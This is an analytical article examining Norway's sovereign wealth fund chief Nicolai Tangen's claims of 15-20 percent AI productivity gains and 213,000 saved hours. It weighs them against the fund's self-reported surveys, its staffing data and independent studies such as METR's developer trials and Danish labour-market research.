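# Nicolai Tangen's claims about AI productivity gains at Norway's sovereign wealth fund

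## What Tangen and the fund have claimed since 2025

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of Norway's central bank, manages the Government Pension Fund Global, the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad in shares, bonds, property and renewable energy. The finance ministry sets the mandate and benchmark index, and NBIM invests within those limits. According to NBIM's account of its 2023-2025 strategy, the fund was worth 21,268 billion kroner, roughly 2 trillion US dollars, at the end of 2025, and NBIM had 678 employees. Its chief executive is Nicolai Tangen, a former hedge fund manager. Each year he appears before the finance committee of the Storting, the Norwegian parliament, to account for how NBIM has managed the money.

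Tangen is also a loud advocate of AI. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026) notes that he once described firms that fail to adopt the technology as "complete morons". Since the spring of 2025, he and NBIM have claimed that AI raised their own staff's productivity by 15 percent, then by about 20 percent, then by over 20 percent. On one occasion they gave the gain as a total of 213,000 hours. Most of these figures come from internal surveys in which employees judge their own gains. The wording of the claims varies, sometimes enough to change what the figure means.

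### The 10 percent target of 2023

Tangen's productivity figures began as a target. In June 2023 he told Fortune that NBIM needed to aim for a "10% productivity improvement in the firm over the next 12 months" (Thier, 2023, *The CEO who manages one of the world's biggest sovereign wealth funds*). He repeated the target that November at a Reuters conference in New York. *Norway wealth fund CEO says it is using AI to deploy capital* (Nguyen and Fouche, 2023) reports that he had plucked the 10 percent "straight out of the air" and then put it to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who answered, "I think 20%, you can do."

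That appears to be the first time anyone applied the 20 percent figure to NBIM, and it was an off-the-cuff guess by a man who sells AI. Neither article mentions a baseline or how NBIM would know whether it had hit the target.

### The claims in date order

The first result to reach the international press was a reported 15 percent productivity gain from AI tools. On 13 May 2025, Rogelberg (2025) wrote in *Norway Wealth Fund is freezing hiring to focus on AI use* that this was the average increase employees reported in an NBIM survey that year. NBIM declined to comment for the article. A day later, Semafor's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund turns to AI* (2025) attributed the figure to Tangen, who had "previously cited internal polls claiming a 15% productivity gain". Neither article quotes him giving the figure.

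Tangen addressed the Storting's finance committee on the day Rogelberg's article appeared. *Tangen: Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (Tangen, 2025), the published text of his address, contains no percentage for productivity. He told the committee that NBIM now gathers news about companies in more than 16 languages and structures it for analysis, a job that used to take days and now takes 10 minutes. He also cited lower trading costs and said he expected no further growth in staff.

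**July 2025.** Two months later, Tangen was quoted giving a higher figure. On 15 July the American AI company Anthropic launched a version of its Claude models for banks and investors. PPC Land, a trade news site for the marketing industry, covered the launch and quoted Tangen as saying that Claude had "fundamentally transformed the way we work at NBIM". He added, "we estimate that we have achieved ~20% productivity gains", which he said was "equivalent to 213,000 hours". Anthropic's sales page for the product, *Transform financial services with Claude*, included the same statement in a copy stored in August 2025. Tangen did not cite a survey or any other basis for the estimate in the statement.

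In August 2025, Tangen shared a stage with Birgitte Bryne, NBIM's chief technology and operating officer, at Arendalsuka, an annual political gathering on Norway's south coast. According to *Attacking on all sides*, a report in Top1000funds, a trade publication for large investors, he told the audience that the fund had raised its efficiency goal to a 20 percent increase, in the hope of being almost "50 per cent more effective" in two years. He denied that the purpose was to save money or dismiss people, and said NBIM wanted to achieve more with the same resources. On tracking the gains, Bryne said it was important to have people "themselves quantify" what had helped them.

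**October 2025.** Anthropic then published a longer customer story, *NBIM accelerates sovereign wealth management with enterprise-wide AI transformation*, which Anthropic's list of such stories dates to 6 October 2025. Its headline figure is "20% time saved", qualified in smaller print as "weekly per employee on Claude assisted analytical and operational tasks". Further down, Anthropic attributes the figure to internal surveys and puts it at more than 20 percent of employees' time each week "on AI-assisted tasks". The story does not include the earlier figure of 213,000 hours.

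NBIM itself made a version of the claim in its closing report on its 2023-2025 strategy. The report includes figures for the end of 2025, so it is later than the customer story. In it, NBIM says it has adopted AI tools throughout the organisation, "with self-reported efficiency gains exceeding 20 percent". Because NBIM describes the gains as self-reported, anyone who quotes the figure as a measurement is claiming more than NBIM does.

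Tangen first gave the Storting a percentage for the fund's productivity gain from AI on 5 May 2026. Tangen (2026) told the finance committee that all 680 employees used AI daily and that more than half used coding tools. He said the most recent internal survey, "in which employees report on their own usage", showed that "we have reached our target of a productivity gain of over 20 per cent". He added that NBIM had not achieved this by replacing people with machines, and that portfolio managers were analysing more data and legal staff were processing cases more quickly.

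This version is the most careful about its basis, because Tangen told the members, in the same sentence as the number, that it came from a survey that asked employees about themselves. It also appears to be the latest. He spoke at Arendalsuka again in August 2026, but the news coverage was about the danger to the fund's investments. Digi.no's *Tangen: Oljefondet sårbart for KI-boble* ("Tangen: Oil fund vulnerable to AI bubble", 2026) reported that he asked the audience to prepare for a steep fall in the fund's value or, at worst, its complete loss.

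### A customer's praise on a seller's page

The July 2025 statement is the most specific of the claims and the only one that gives a number of hours. It is also advertising, because it appeared on a page that invites readers to contact the sales team at Anthropic, which makes Claude and sells it to financial firms. The page also carried praise from executives at the insurer AIG, the card company Visa, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and several others. Vendors choose which customers to quote and have no reason to include unenthusiastic ones.

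NBIM also helped Anthropic with its marketing on another occasion. On 15 May 2025, two days after Tangen's first speech to the Storting on the subject, two NBIM managers were billed as speakers at a marketing webinar with Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The invitation, Anthropic's *Transforming the world's largest sovereign wealth fund with Agentic AI* (2025), promised NBIM's first-hand experience of "successfully deploying AI and measuring its impact". This does not make the 20 percent figure false, but the wording served a commercial purpose. The customer story also does not independently confirm the quotation, because the same company published both about the same client.

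Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude for Financial Services* (2025), seems to have once included the quotation but no longer does. PPC Land's coverage of the launch reproduced statements from four customers, Bridgewater, NBIM, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and AIG. A copy of the announcement stored in May 2026 has the other three statements word for word, but nothing from Tangen. At the foot of the page, Anthropic has added a note dated 10 April 2026: "We removed a mention of a partner." The note does not identify the partner or give a reason, and it may refer to NBIM or another company. Tangen's speech to the Storting a few weeks later does not settle the matter. In it he repeated the claim of a gain above 20 percent, but did not give the figure in hours or name Claude.

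### Where the statements do not fit together

The claim in July 2025 was that NBIM had achieved a productivity gain of about 20 percent from AI. In August, 20 percent was presented as the new goal, and in May 2026 as a goal NBIM had "already" reached.

The conflict may come partly from the reporting, because Top1000funds paraphrased the raised goal and put only the words about being 50 percent more effective in quotation marks. The statements would also be consistent if Tangen meant 20 percent a year. Two such years compound to 44 percent (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), which is close to his "almost" 50, and the August goal would then come on top of what NBIM had gained by July. But he did not put it that way in any of these statements, and in May 2026 he spoke of one target with no starting date.

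The figures may instead all be measured from the same point, before staff had AI tools. The reported gain would then have risen from 15 to about 20 percent between May and July 2025 and barely changed since, though "exceeding 20" and "over 20" are too vague to be sure. That would leave NBIM far from the 50 percent it hoped to reach by the summer of 2027.

Sources also disagree about when Tangen set the 20 percent goal. King (2026), in *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund*, reported on a talk that NBIM engineer Oscar Hjelde gave at an AI conference in Singapore in June 2026, and described the 20 percent as a goal the chief executive had set three years earlier. But the goal at that time was 10 percent. Thier and the two Reuters reporters quoted Tangen on it then, five months apart, and their accounts agree, which makes them better evidence than a summary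 written in 2026. The later account may combine the original target with its successor, or with Altman's reply.

The correction partly favours NBIM. The fund raised its target instead of lowering it to match the result, and the 15 percent figure from spring 2025 already exceeded the original target of 10 percent, although the survey came well after the 12-month period had ended.

The 20 percent gain in Tangen's July statement may not all be due to Claude, because NBIM's staff also had other AI tools. The sentence with the figure begins "With Claude", so a reader would credit Claude with the whole gain. In its review of 2023, NBIM reported that it had introduced Copilot, Microsoft's brand of AI assistant, throughout the organisation. King adds that the first phase of NBIM's AI programme gave all staff GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two tools for writing code. Hjelde told the Arendalsuka audience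 that NBIM made GPT-5 available to every employee on the evening OpenAI released it in August 2025. That was three weeks too late to affect the July figure, but it is relevant to every later one.

Claude may well account for most of the gain, though not necessarily all, since Top1000funds' *How NBIM spots portfolio managers' biases using AI* calls it the main AI tool at NBIM. None of the statements divides the gain between tools. In its own publication, NBIM credits the gain to AI tools in general and mentions partnerships with several providers. The July wording is the outlier, so NBIM's own wording is safer to cite for the percentage.

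Finally, the sources differ on what the 20 percent measures. Tangen spoke of productivity in July 2025 and May 2026, Top1000funds and the strategy report refer to efficiency, and Anthropic's customer story refers to time saved. These terms are not interchangeable, since someone who needs 20 percent less time for the same work produces 25 percent more per hour. The customer story also appears to limit the saving to tasks done with AI. If such tasks filled half of an employee's week, a 20 percent saving on them would free only a tenth of the week. But the wording could also mean that AI-assisted tasks free up a fifth of all working time, and the rest of the story doesn't clarify which is meant.

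Tangen did not say what period the 213,000 hours cover or how many employees they apply to, so the figure is hard to check against the size of the staff.

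## How a staff survey becomes 213,000 hours

The figure of 213,000 hours probably comes from multiplying the survey's 20 percent by a year's working time for the whole of NBIM, not from adding up timesheets. Dividing 213,000 by 20 percent gives almost exactly that working time. This is an inference, since neither Tangen nor Anthropic explained the calculation when they published the figure. If it is correct, the hours are only as reliable as the survey and are not separate evidence of a gain.

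### What NBIM has disclosed about the survey

NBIM has said little about how it runs the survey. Tangen (2026) says in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* that employees report on their own use of AI, and that Bryne, the technology chief, wants them to say what has not helped as well as what has. Top1000funds reports that NBIM also monitors which tools people use most and which they ignore. Such data can show that people use the tools, but not how long their work would have taken without them.

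To judge the result, a reader would need the wording of the question, the response rate, the baseline, the period, and whether employees subtracted the time they spent checking and correcting AI output. None of these appears in Tangen's two speeches to the Storting, in Anthropic's customer story or in the passage on AI in NBIM's *Strategy 25 close out report*.

The wording of the question and the response rate could each change the figure considerably. NBIM may have asked for hours saved per week, for extra output, or for a choice between ranges such as 10 to 20 percent, and the same employee could answer these questions differently. Enthusiasts may also be more likely to reply. If half the staff replied and reported an average gain of 20 percent, while the other half gained only 10 percent, the true average would be 15 percent.

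The baseline could be the time before AI or just the previous year. *How Norway has changed the financial world with AI*, Novyny.LIVE's summary of a Bloomberg interview with Tangen, suggests the previous year. It reports a 15 percent efficiency gain for 2024 and says Tangen expected 20 percent in 2025 and another 20 percent in 2026. The first two gains would compound to 38 percent (1.15 × 1.20 = 1.38), and the 20 percent in the July 2025 statement would be only the 2025 gain. But the summary is second-hand, and in May 2026 Tangen spoke of a single target of over 20 percent.

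Time spent checking work can reduce the hours AI saves at NBIM. Fund officials told a seminar in March 2026 that AI systems could not yet make investment decisions because they still made errors, Reuters reported. According to Novyny.LIVE, at least two people check all code by hand. Suppose an employee uses AI to write a script in one hour instead of three, but two reviewers each need an extra half hour because the employee knows the code less well. The employee may report saving two hours, although the extra review time reduces NBIM's saving to one.

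Two people can also report the same saving. Thomas Larsen, a lead portfolio manager at NBIM, told a conference at Stanford that he now gives AI the tasks his managers gave him when he was a junior analyst 12 years ago, according to *Inside NBIM’s AI playbook to hone investment edge* (2025). If a manager and the analyst who no longer does this work both count the hours it used to take, the survey average will be too high.

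### The calculation behind the hours

If 213,000 hours are 20 percent of NBIM's working time, the total is 1,065,000 hours (213,000 ÷ 0.20). NBIM had 676 employees at the end of 2024, according to Rogelberg, so each would work about 1,575 hours a year.

About 1,575 hours is close to a full working year in Norway. The 37.5-hour week common in Norwegian collective agreements comes to 1,950 hours over 52 weeks. Five weeks of holiday and about ten public holidays reduce this to roughly 1,690. Another three weeks for illness, parental leave and other absences would bring it to about 1,575, or 210 days of 7.5 hours. Multiplying 676 employees by 210 days, 7.5 hours and 20 percent gives 212,940, which rounds to 213,000.

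The match is striking, but other combinations of headcount and working hours would also produce 213,000. The DESK's *Roster of finance heavyweights welcomes Claude Finance with acclaim*, one of the trade reports that carried Tangen's statement, gives the headcount in the 2024 annual report as 703, which would require each person to work 1,515 hours a year. Anthropic's customer story refers to more than 600 active Claude users, and 600 people would each have to work 1,775 hours. Both are plausible working years, particularly in finance, where long hours are common. NBIM's offices in London, New York and Singapore also have different holidays and working weeks from Oslo.

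The 213,000 hours are almost certainly based on the 20 percent figure, and they cover about a year's work by all or nearly all of the staff. If NBIM had applied the 15 percent average from the spring survey, each of the 676 employees would have had to work 2,100 hours a year, or more than 40 a week with no holidays. If the 20 percent saving covered only six months, the working year would have to be 3,150 hours.

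Staff had also probably not yet saved 213,000 hours when Tangen gave the figure in July 2025. If the average gain was still 15 percent that spring, it is very unlikely to have averaged 20 percent over the twelve months to July. The figure is better understood as the number of hours NBIM would save in a full year if the 20 percent gain held.

### A time saving is not the same as a productivity gain

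Economists usually define productivity as output per hour worked. Norges Bank (2026), the central bank that NBIM is part of, used this measure in a speech on slowing productivity growth. By that definition, an employee who becomes 20 percent more productive can do the same work in 1 ÷ 1.20, or 83.3 percent, of the time, which frees 16.7 percent of the working year rather than 20 percent.

The table applies several readings of the survey to the same 1,065,000 hours. It converts the hours into full-time jobs at 1,575 hours each.

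| Reading of the survey result | Working time freed | Hours a year | Full-time jobs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 percent less time for the same work | 20.0% | 213,000 | 135 |
| 20 percent more output per hour | 16.7% | 177,500 | 113 |
| 15 percent less time for the same work | 15.0% | 159,750 | 101 |
| 15 percent more output per hour | 13.0% | 138,900 | 88 |
| 20 percent less time on tasks that fill half the week | 10.0% | 106,500 | 68 |

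Tangen called the 20 percent a productivity gain, but the hours fit a time saving better. For a 20 percent rise in output per hour to save 213,000 hours, total working time would have to be 1,278,000 hours, or about 1,890 per employee. That is possible for people who regularly work overtime, but well above the ordinary Norwegian working year. Whoever did the calculation probably took 20 percent of all working hours without converting the productivity gain into a time saving. If employees were estimating extra output, this mistake added 35,500 hours.

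The last row assumes that the saving applies only to AI-assisted tasks, as Anthropic's customer story may imply. If so, it was wrong to multiply the survey answer by everyone's total hours. Half the week is only an illustration, because Anthropic does not give the share of work that staff do with AI.

The 135 jobs figure is a fifth of 676 employees, so, like the hours figure, it is not independent evidence. It does help convey the size of the claim, which is equivalent to everyone from portfolio managers to compliance staff saving an hour and a half every working day.

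### How much time specific tasks could save

NBIM has described some of its AI projects in enough detail to compare them with the total. One tool helps portfolio managers prepare for meetings with company executives by drafting an agenda from investment papers, notes of earlier meetings and recent news. King reports that there are roughly 3,200 such meetings a year, that managers typically spend three hours preparing for each, and that the tool saves a significant portion of this time.

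That preparation adds up to 9,600 hours a year. Even if AI eliminated all of it, the saving would be 4.5 percent of the 213,000 hours. If three people prepared for each meeting, the share would be 13.5 percent, and reaching the full total would take 22 people per meeting. The comparison is also generous to Tangen's claim, because NBIM may not have had the tool when he gave the figure, eleven months before King described it in June 2026.

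News monitoring is harder to assess. The fuller version of Tangen's July statement, on the financial technology site Finovate, lists automated monitoring of news about 9,000 companies among the uses of Claude. Two months earlier, in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Tangen (2025) told the Storting that an overview of news in more than 16 languages used to take days and now takes 10 minutes. He did not say how many companies one overview covered or how often staff produced one.

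If one employee had spent three days a week on this work, AI would save about 1,160 hours a year, or half a percent of the 213,000-hour total. If the work had instead taken two days per company, a single round of 9,000 companies would take 135,000 hours, the full-time work of 86 people. Doing a round every week would take about 4,500 people, more than six times NBIM's staff.

NBIM cannot have done that by hand, so full-scale monitoring in so many languages must be largely new work that AI made possible. Tangen described it in much the same way. In 2025 he told the committee that the aim was "not primarily to save costs" but to collect and compile information better. A year later he said NBIM could now monitor all its companies in most of the world's languages at any time. The monitoring may be worth more to the fund than saved hours, but AI cannot have freed hours that nobody used to spend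 on it. An employee who thinks "this would have taken me a week" might still report a week saved.

New monitoring can add to the workload. NBIM uses an AI system to screen its portfolio for risks such as supply-chain disruption, and analysts investigate the possible problems it flags. Investigating each warning takes time they would not have spent before, though it may save the fund money.

Small savings on frequent tasks could account for more. Tangen's July statement also credited Claude with more efficient voting at shareholder meetings. NBIM voted on 334,302 proposals in 2023-2025, or about 111,000 a year. Saving ten minutes on each would free some 18,600 hours a year, nearly 9 percent of the 213,000, though many routine votes may already have taken NBIM less than ten minutes.

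Software is probably the largest item. NBIM says more than 300 employees contribute directly to IT development. If AI saved 300 of them a fifth of their working year, that would be 94,500 hours, or 44 percent of the total. But some of these people work in investment or legal teams and did not write software before. A lawyer who builds a small tool with Claude has gained a new ability, but has not saved the hours a programmer would have needed to build it.

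The tasks NBIM has described therefore do not come close to proving the total, but they don't rule it out. An office worker who reads, summarises and drafts for most of the day might well save 90 minutes with a good AI tool, but it is less obvious that the average employee does.

### Pressure on the people who answer

Staff answered the survey knowing what their chief executive wanted to hear. In the Bloomberg interview of May 2025, Tangen said that using AI was not voluntary and that "If you don't use it, you will never be promoted." Argaam's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO* (2025) gives the same account of the interview and adds that people who don't use AI may not get hired. Larsen recalled that Tangen once told a staff meeting to "get on board or find a new place to work". Tangen gave other companies similar advice, telling Fortune (2025) that people dislike change and "you need to force them."

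An employee in that position has a reason to report a large gain, because a very low estimate could suggest that they don't use the tools or use them badly. That incentive depends heavily on whether the survey was anonymous, which NBIM has not said in its public descriptions of it.

The target may also have influenced employees who tried to answer honestly. Few know how long last week's work would have taken without AI, so they have to guess, and they may start from a number that management repeats. NBIM had announced the 20 percent goal by August 2025, months before Tangen told the Storting that staff had reached it. The earlier average of 15 percent fits this explanation less well, because it does not match any target that Tangen is reported to have set.

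Employees also have some reason to give low estimates, because they may worry that saying AI does a large part of their work will make them look redundant. Tangen has said he does not intend to dismiss people, which should reduce that fear, but he has also warned that people who do not use AI will eventually lose their jobs to those who do. On balance, the setting probably raises the estimates, but NBIM has published nothing that shows by how much.

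The survey still has strengths. Staff know their own tasks better than any outsider, and much of their work at NBIM leaves no simple record of output. A count of finished legal memos, for example, would not measure their difficulty or quality. Tangen says all 680 employees use AI every day, so an average for the whole organisation is at least not a projection from a few enthusiasts. Making AI use compulsory also brings in the sceptics. Tangen estimated that 10 to 20 percent of staff resisted at first, and a survey of volunteers would probably have missed them.

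NBIM also openly describes the gains as self-reported, which is their main weakness. The method is reasonable for Bryne's purpose of finding out which tools help, because the better tools will still rank higher if everyone exaggerates to a similar degree. But any overall exaggeration would inflate the percentage for the whole organisation, and multiplying that percentage by a million working hours would carry the error into the total. NBIM says the next phase of its AI work will focus on projects "with measurable results", which could provide firmer evidence to compare with the estimates.

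## How far self-reported gains match measured ones

NBIM's average productivity gain of 15 percent met scepticism as soon as it reached the international press. In the article that reported the figure, Rogelberg compared it with an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives. A quarter of them said AI projects had delivered the promised return on investment, and 16 percent said they had extended such projects across the company.

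The comparison is loose because return on investment depends on what a project costs and earns, whereas NBIM asked employees about their own work. An employee can save an hour a day with a tool that never pays for itself. IBM's figures are also opinions, from executives judging projects at their own companies. About half of those executives said AI had created value beyond lower costs.

Rogelberg's other example was Klarna, a Swedish payments company that froze hiring and said its chatbot could do the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna would hire people again. This is a fair warning for NBIM, because employees' reports of time saved won't show any decline in quality. Klarna continued to use AI, however. It kept its policy of not replacing employees who leave,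 and took on freelancers for customer service.

The Storting's finance committee did not take up the matter that spring, and Tangen had given it no percentage to examine that year. Its report on the fund, Stortinget's *Innstilling fra finanskomiteen om Statens pensjonsfond 2025* (2025), came out two weeks after Tangen's speech and does not mention the staff survey. The report contains 44 proposals from single parties or groups of parties. Most concern weapons makers, Israel, coal and the climate, and none concerns NBIM's use of AI.

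### A trial in which programmers misjudged AI

The clearest evidence that people can misjudge their own gains comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

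Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

These programmers' forecasts for individual tasks matched the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the programmers misjudged how AI affected those times. NBIM asks its staff about that same effect, so an employee who knows the job thoroughly can still give a poor answer.

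Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Someone looking back on such a task may remember the quick first draft better than the time spent fixing it.

Even the measured times came from the programmers' own records, which the researchers could partly check against the recordings. But the programmers recorded their hours for each task, and they also did similar tasks without AI for comparison. NBIM has not described any such comparison in its survey.

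The programmers' mistaken estimate was also 20 percent, but this is a coincidence, and nobody can correct NBIM's figure by subtracting the trial's error. The programmers knew their code very well, and their projects averaged 1.1 million lines. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both factors contributed to the slowdown, and said that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might gain substantially. An NBIM analyst building a first small tool is in that position. The timing and tools are more comparable. The trial ran from February to June 2025, around the time NBIM's staff reported their 15 percent, and NBIM uses both Cursor and Claude. The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI saves them time, but it does not show that NBIM's staff were wrong.

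### Newer tools and a harder experiment

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group of 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The table gives the estimates with their confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
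|---|---|---|
| 16 programmers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data alone do not prove a gain. METR still thinks that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025 and that the new estimates are too low. Many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, so those who expected the most from it tended not to take part. Of those who did, 30 to 50 percent said they left some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

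The follow-up weakens one objection to Tangen's later claims, that AI slows experienced people down. A 20 percent time saving is within the interval for the returning programmers but outside the interval for the new ones, although the missing tasks could explain the latter result.

It is less clear whether programmers still overestimate their gains as much as they did in early 2025. In a separate report in May 2026, METR (2026) noted that surveys tend to show larger gains than field experiments, but it knew of only one study that had collected both kinds of data for the same people and the same measure. That study was METR's own first trial, so the best estimate of the error comes from 16 programmers.

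### Faster work and more valuable work

The May report presents METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR asked them how much faster AI made their work and, with three different wordings, how much more valuable. The median answer was three times as fast, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across the three wordings.

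The gap probably arises partly because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In METR's example, a researcher quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. If asked how much faster AI made the work, the researcher would count the whole difference as time saved. The same problem applies to NBIM's large-scale news monitoring, though NBIM may value the result much more than the researcher values the dashboard.

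METR doubts that the gains are as large as its respondents reported. Its staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The researchers examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. They could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

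NBIM's staff reported smaller gains than this group. The median respondent said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, a gain of 30 percent, when NBIM's average was 15 percent. For March 2026 the median was 2 times, a gain of 100 percent, against NBIM's "over 20 per cent". Programmers and researchers may have more to gain than people in compliance or property management, and NBIM may have asked a different question. But nothing here suggests that pressure from Tangen pushed his staff's answers above what keen users elsewhere report.

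METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains, because they may give less biased answers than the employees themselves.

### Time savings and official records in Denmark

NBIM's staff report much larger gains than ordinary office workers do. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that Danish workers saved an average of 3 percent of their time, or about 14 minutes in a 7.5-hour day. The two economists used surveys from late 2023 and late 2024. The second survey had responses from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect early. NBIM also employs people in several of these occupations, including accountants, legal professionals, software developers and IT support staff.

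The economists linked the answers to official records of pay and working hours. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The average effect on both pay and hours was close to zero. The first version of the study ruled out effects above 1 percent. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the expanded version, ruled out effects above 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who reported substantial gains.

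The fairest comparison for NBIM is with employers that actively promote AI. At Danish workplaces that encouraged AI use, supplied a company chatbot and provided training, 28 percent of workers used chatbots daily and 19 percent reported saving more than an hour a day. NBIM's claimed 20 percent gain would mean the average employee saves an hour and a half a day.

Part of the difference may be real. The Danish answers date from late 2024, before many of the tools NBIM's staff used in 2025 and 2026, and Tangen says everyone at NBIM uses AI every day. Part of it may also come from how people answer surveys. Danish users reported larger benefits where employers encouraged AI, which could mean that encouragement helps people use it well or that they want to agree with their employer, and the survey answers aren't enough to tell which.

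The reported savings could be real even though recorded hours did not change. Salaried employees who finish early usually start something else, and 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. An employee who produced a fifth more in the same week would still have the same recorded hours. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether output rose because they had company accounts only up to 2022. Their results do show that reported savings had not reduced the hours that employers record. Tangen's 213,000 hours should likewise be read as time that staff could spend on other work.

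AI also creates some of that other work. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described involved reviewing AI output or handling ethics and compliance, and 26 percent involved fitting the tools into the workplace.

Humlum and Vestergaard also cite Yotzov and colleagues (2026), who studied whole firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that many had adopted generative AI but saw little effect on employment or on productivity measured by revenue. Those effects, too, are what firms perceived. Revenue is also a poor measure of productivity at NBIM, because the fund's results depend heavily on the markets it invests in.

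### Experiments that found gains

Several experiments have measured clear gains from AI. One of the best known is Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's 2025 study of customer support, which Humlum and Vestergaard list among the experiments that found large productivity gains on specific tasks, with greater benefits for people with less expertise. If the same pattern holds at NBIM, a new analyst would gain more than a portfolio manager with 20 years' experience. But customer-support agents handle many short, similar enquiries, so their output is far easier to count than an investment analyst's.

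For programming, Becker and colleagues cite speedups of 56 percent in an experiment by Peng and colleagues and 21 percent in a company trial by Paradis and colleagues. The second figure is close to NBIM's. But both experiments used artificial tasks. Peng's participants had to build a very basic web server, a common exercise that AI models have probably seen many times in training.

Studies of real programming work have found increases in output of 14 to 51 percent, but they measured output by counting lines of code, saved changes or submissions for review. AI can raise all of these counts without more work getting done. In METR's first trial, programmers with AI wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast, yet took longer to finish.

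A 20 percent gain is therefore well within the range researchers have measured on particular tasks. NBIM's claim is broader because it covers an entire organisation. None of these experiments included portfolio managers, fund lawyers or compliance staff.

### From a single task to a working week

Task-level figures can be much higher still. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated an average time saving of 80 percent. The company had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task took and how long a professional would have needed without AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes unaided. The saving was also about 80 percent for financial analysts' tasks such as interpreting financial data, and about 95 percent for compiling information from reports.

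Anthropic tested how well Claude could estimate the length of 1,000 software tasks with recorded times, and its estimates were only slightly less accurate than the programmers' own. That supports the estimates of how long work takes without AI, but not the estimates of how much time AI saves. The sample came from Anthropic's free and individual paid accounts, so it would not cover a company-wide system like NBIM's. People also probably choose tasks they expect Claude to do well.

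The largest omission is work outside the chat. Claude had no data on how long a user later spent checking an answer, correcting it or returning to the task in another session. Anthropic acknowledges this and says its figures may overstate the gains.

An 80 percent saving on individual tasks would be consistent with NBIM's 20 percent if AI handled a quarter of all work (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20). But suppose each 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude and 30 more minutes of checking outside Claude. The saving would then fall to 47 percent per task and about 12 percent over the whole week.

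## Staff numbers, costs and output at the fund

A saving of a fifth of all working time could show up in NBIM's published figures as fewer employees, lower costs or more work done. Tangen has not promised fewer employees. In May 2025 he told the Storting that NBIM had expanded to create a strong organisation, did not expect further growth in staff, and would focus on "increasing efficiency through technology".

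### A halt to growth

The headline of Rogelberg's article called this a hiring freeze, which is a stronger claim. Under a freeze, NBIM would not replace people who leave, and its headcount would fall. NBIM puts annual staff turnover at roughly 4 to 7 percent, so it has to hire about 27 to 47 people a year to stay at 678. It also took on 40 interns in 2025 and recruits a class of graduates every year. NBIM decided to close its property offices in Tokyo and Paris, but it attributes this to changes in how it runs its property investments, not to AI.

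NBIM's plan for 2026-2028, *A fund for future generations*, has no headcount target. In it, NBIM says that it wants to "maximise the potential of our existing teams" and that "AI will not replace our people", but that people who use AI will outperform those who do not.

| Date | Employees | Fund value (billion kroner) | Value per employee (billion kroner) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2022 | 572 | 12,429 | 21.7 |
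| End of 2024 | 676 | 19,742 | 29.2 |
| End of 2025 | 678 | 21,268 | 31.4 |
| Mid-2026 | 680 | 22,683 | 33.4 |

The last row combines the 680 employees Tangen mentioned in May 2026 with the fund's value at the end of June, from NBIM's half-year report, *The investments* (2026). The table excludes employees of NBIM's wholly owned management companies, who numbered 22 at the end of 2025. The DESK's headcount of 703 for 2024 probably differs from the table's because it includes such employees.

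NBIM's staff grew by 106, or 18.5 percent, in three years, and all but two of those jobs were in place by the end of 2024. Most of the growth came before NBIM reported any gain from AI, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that AI saves labour. NBIM attributes the growth mainly to operations, IT security and risk management. Some of the new staff took over work previously done outside NBIM, because HR and Communications moved over from the central bank and NBIM hired its own people to rely less on consultants. AI may also have added to the need for security staff. In NBIM's annual report for 2025, management warns that criminals' use of AI is making cyberattacks more effective and easier to scale.

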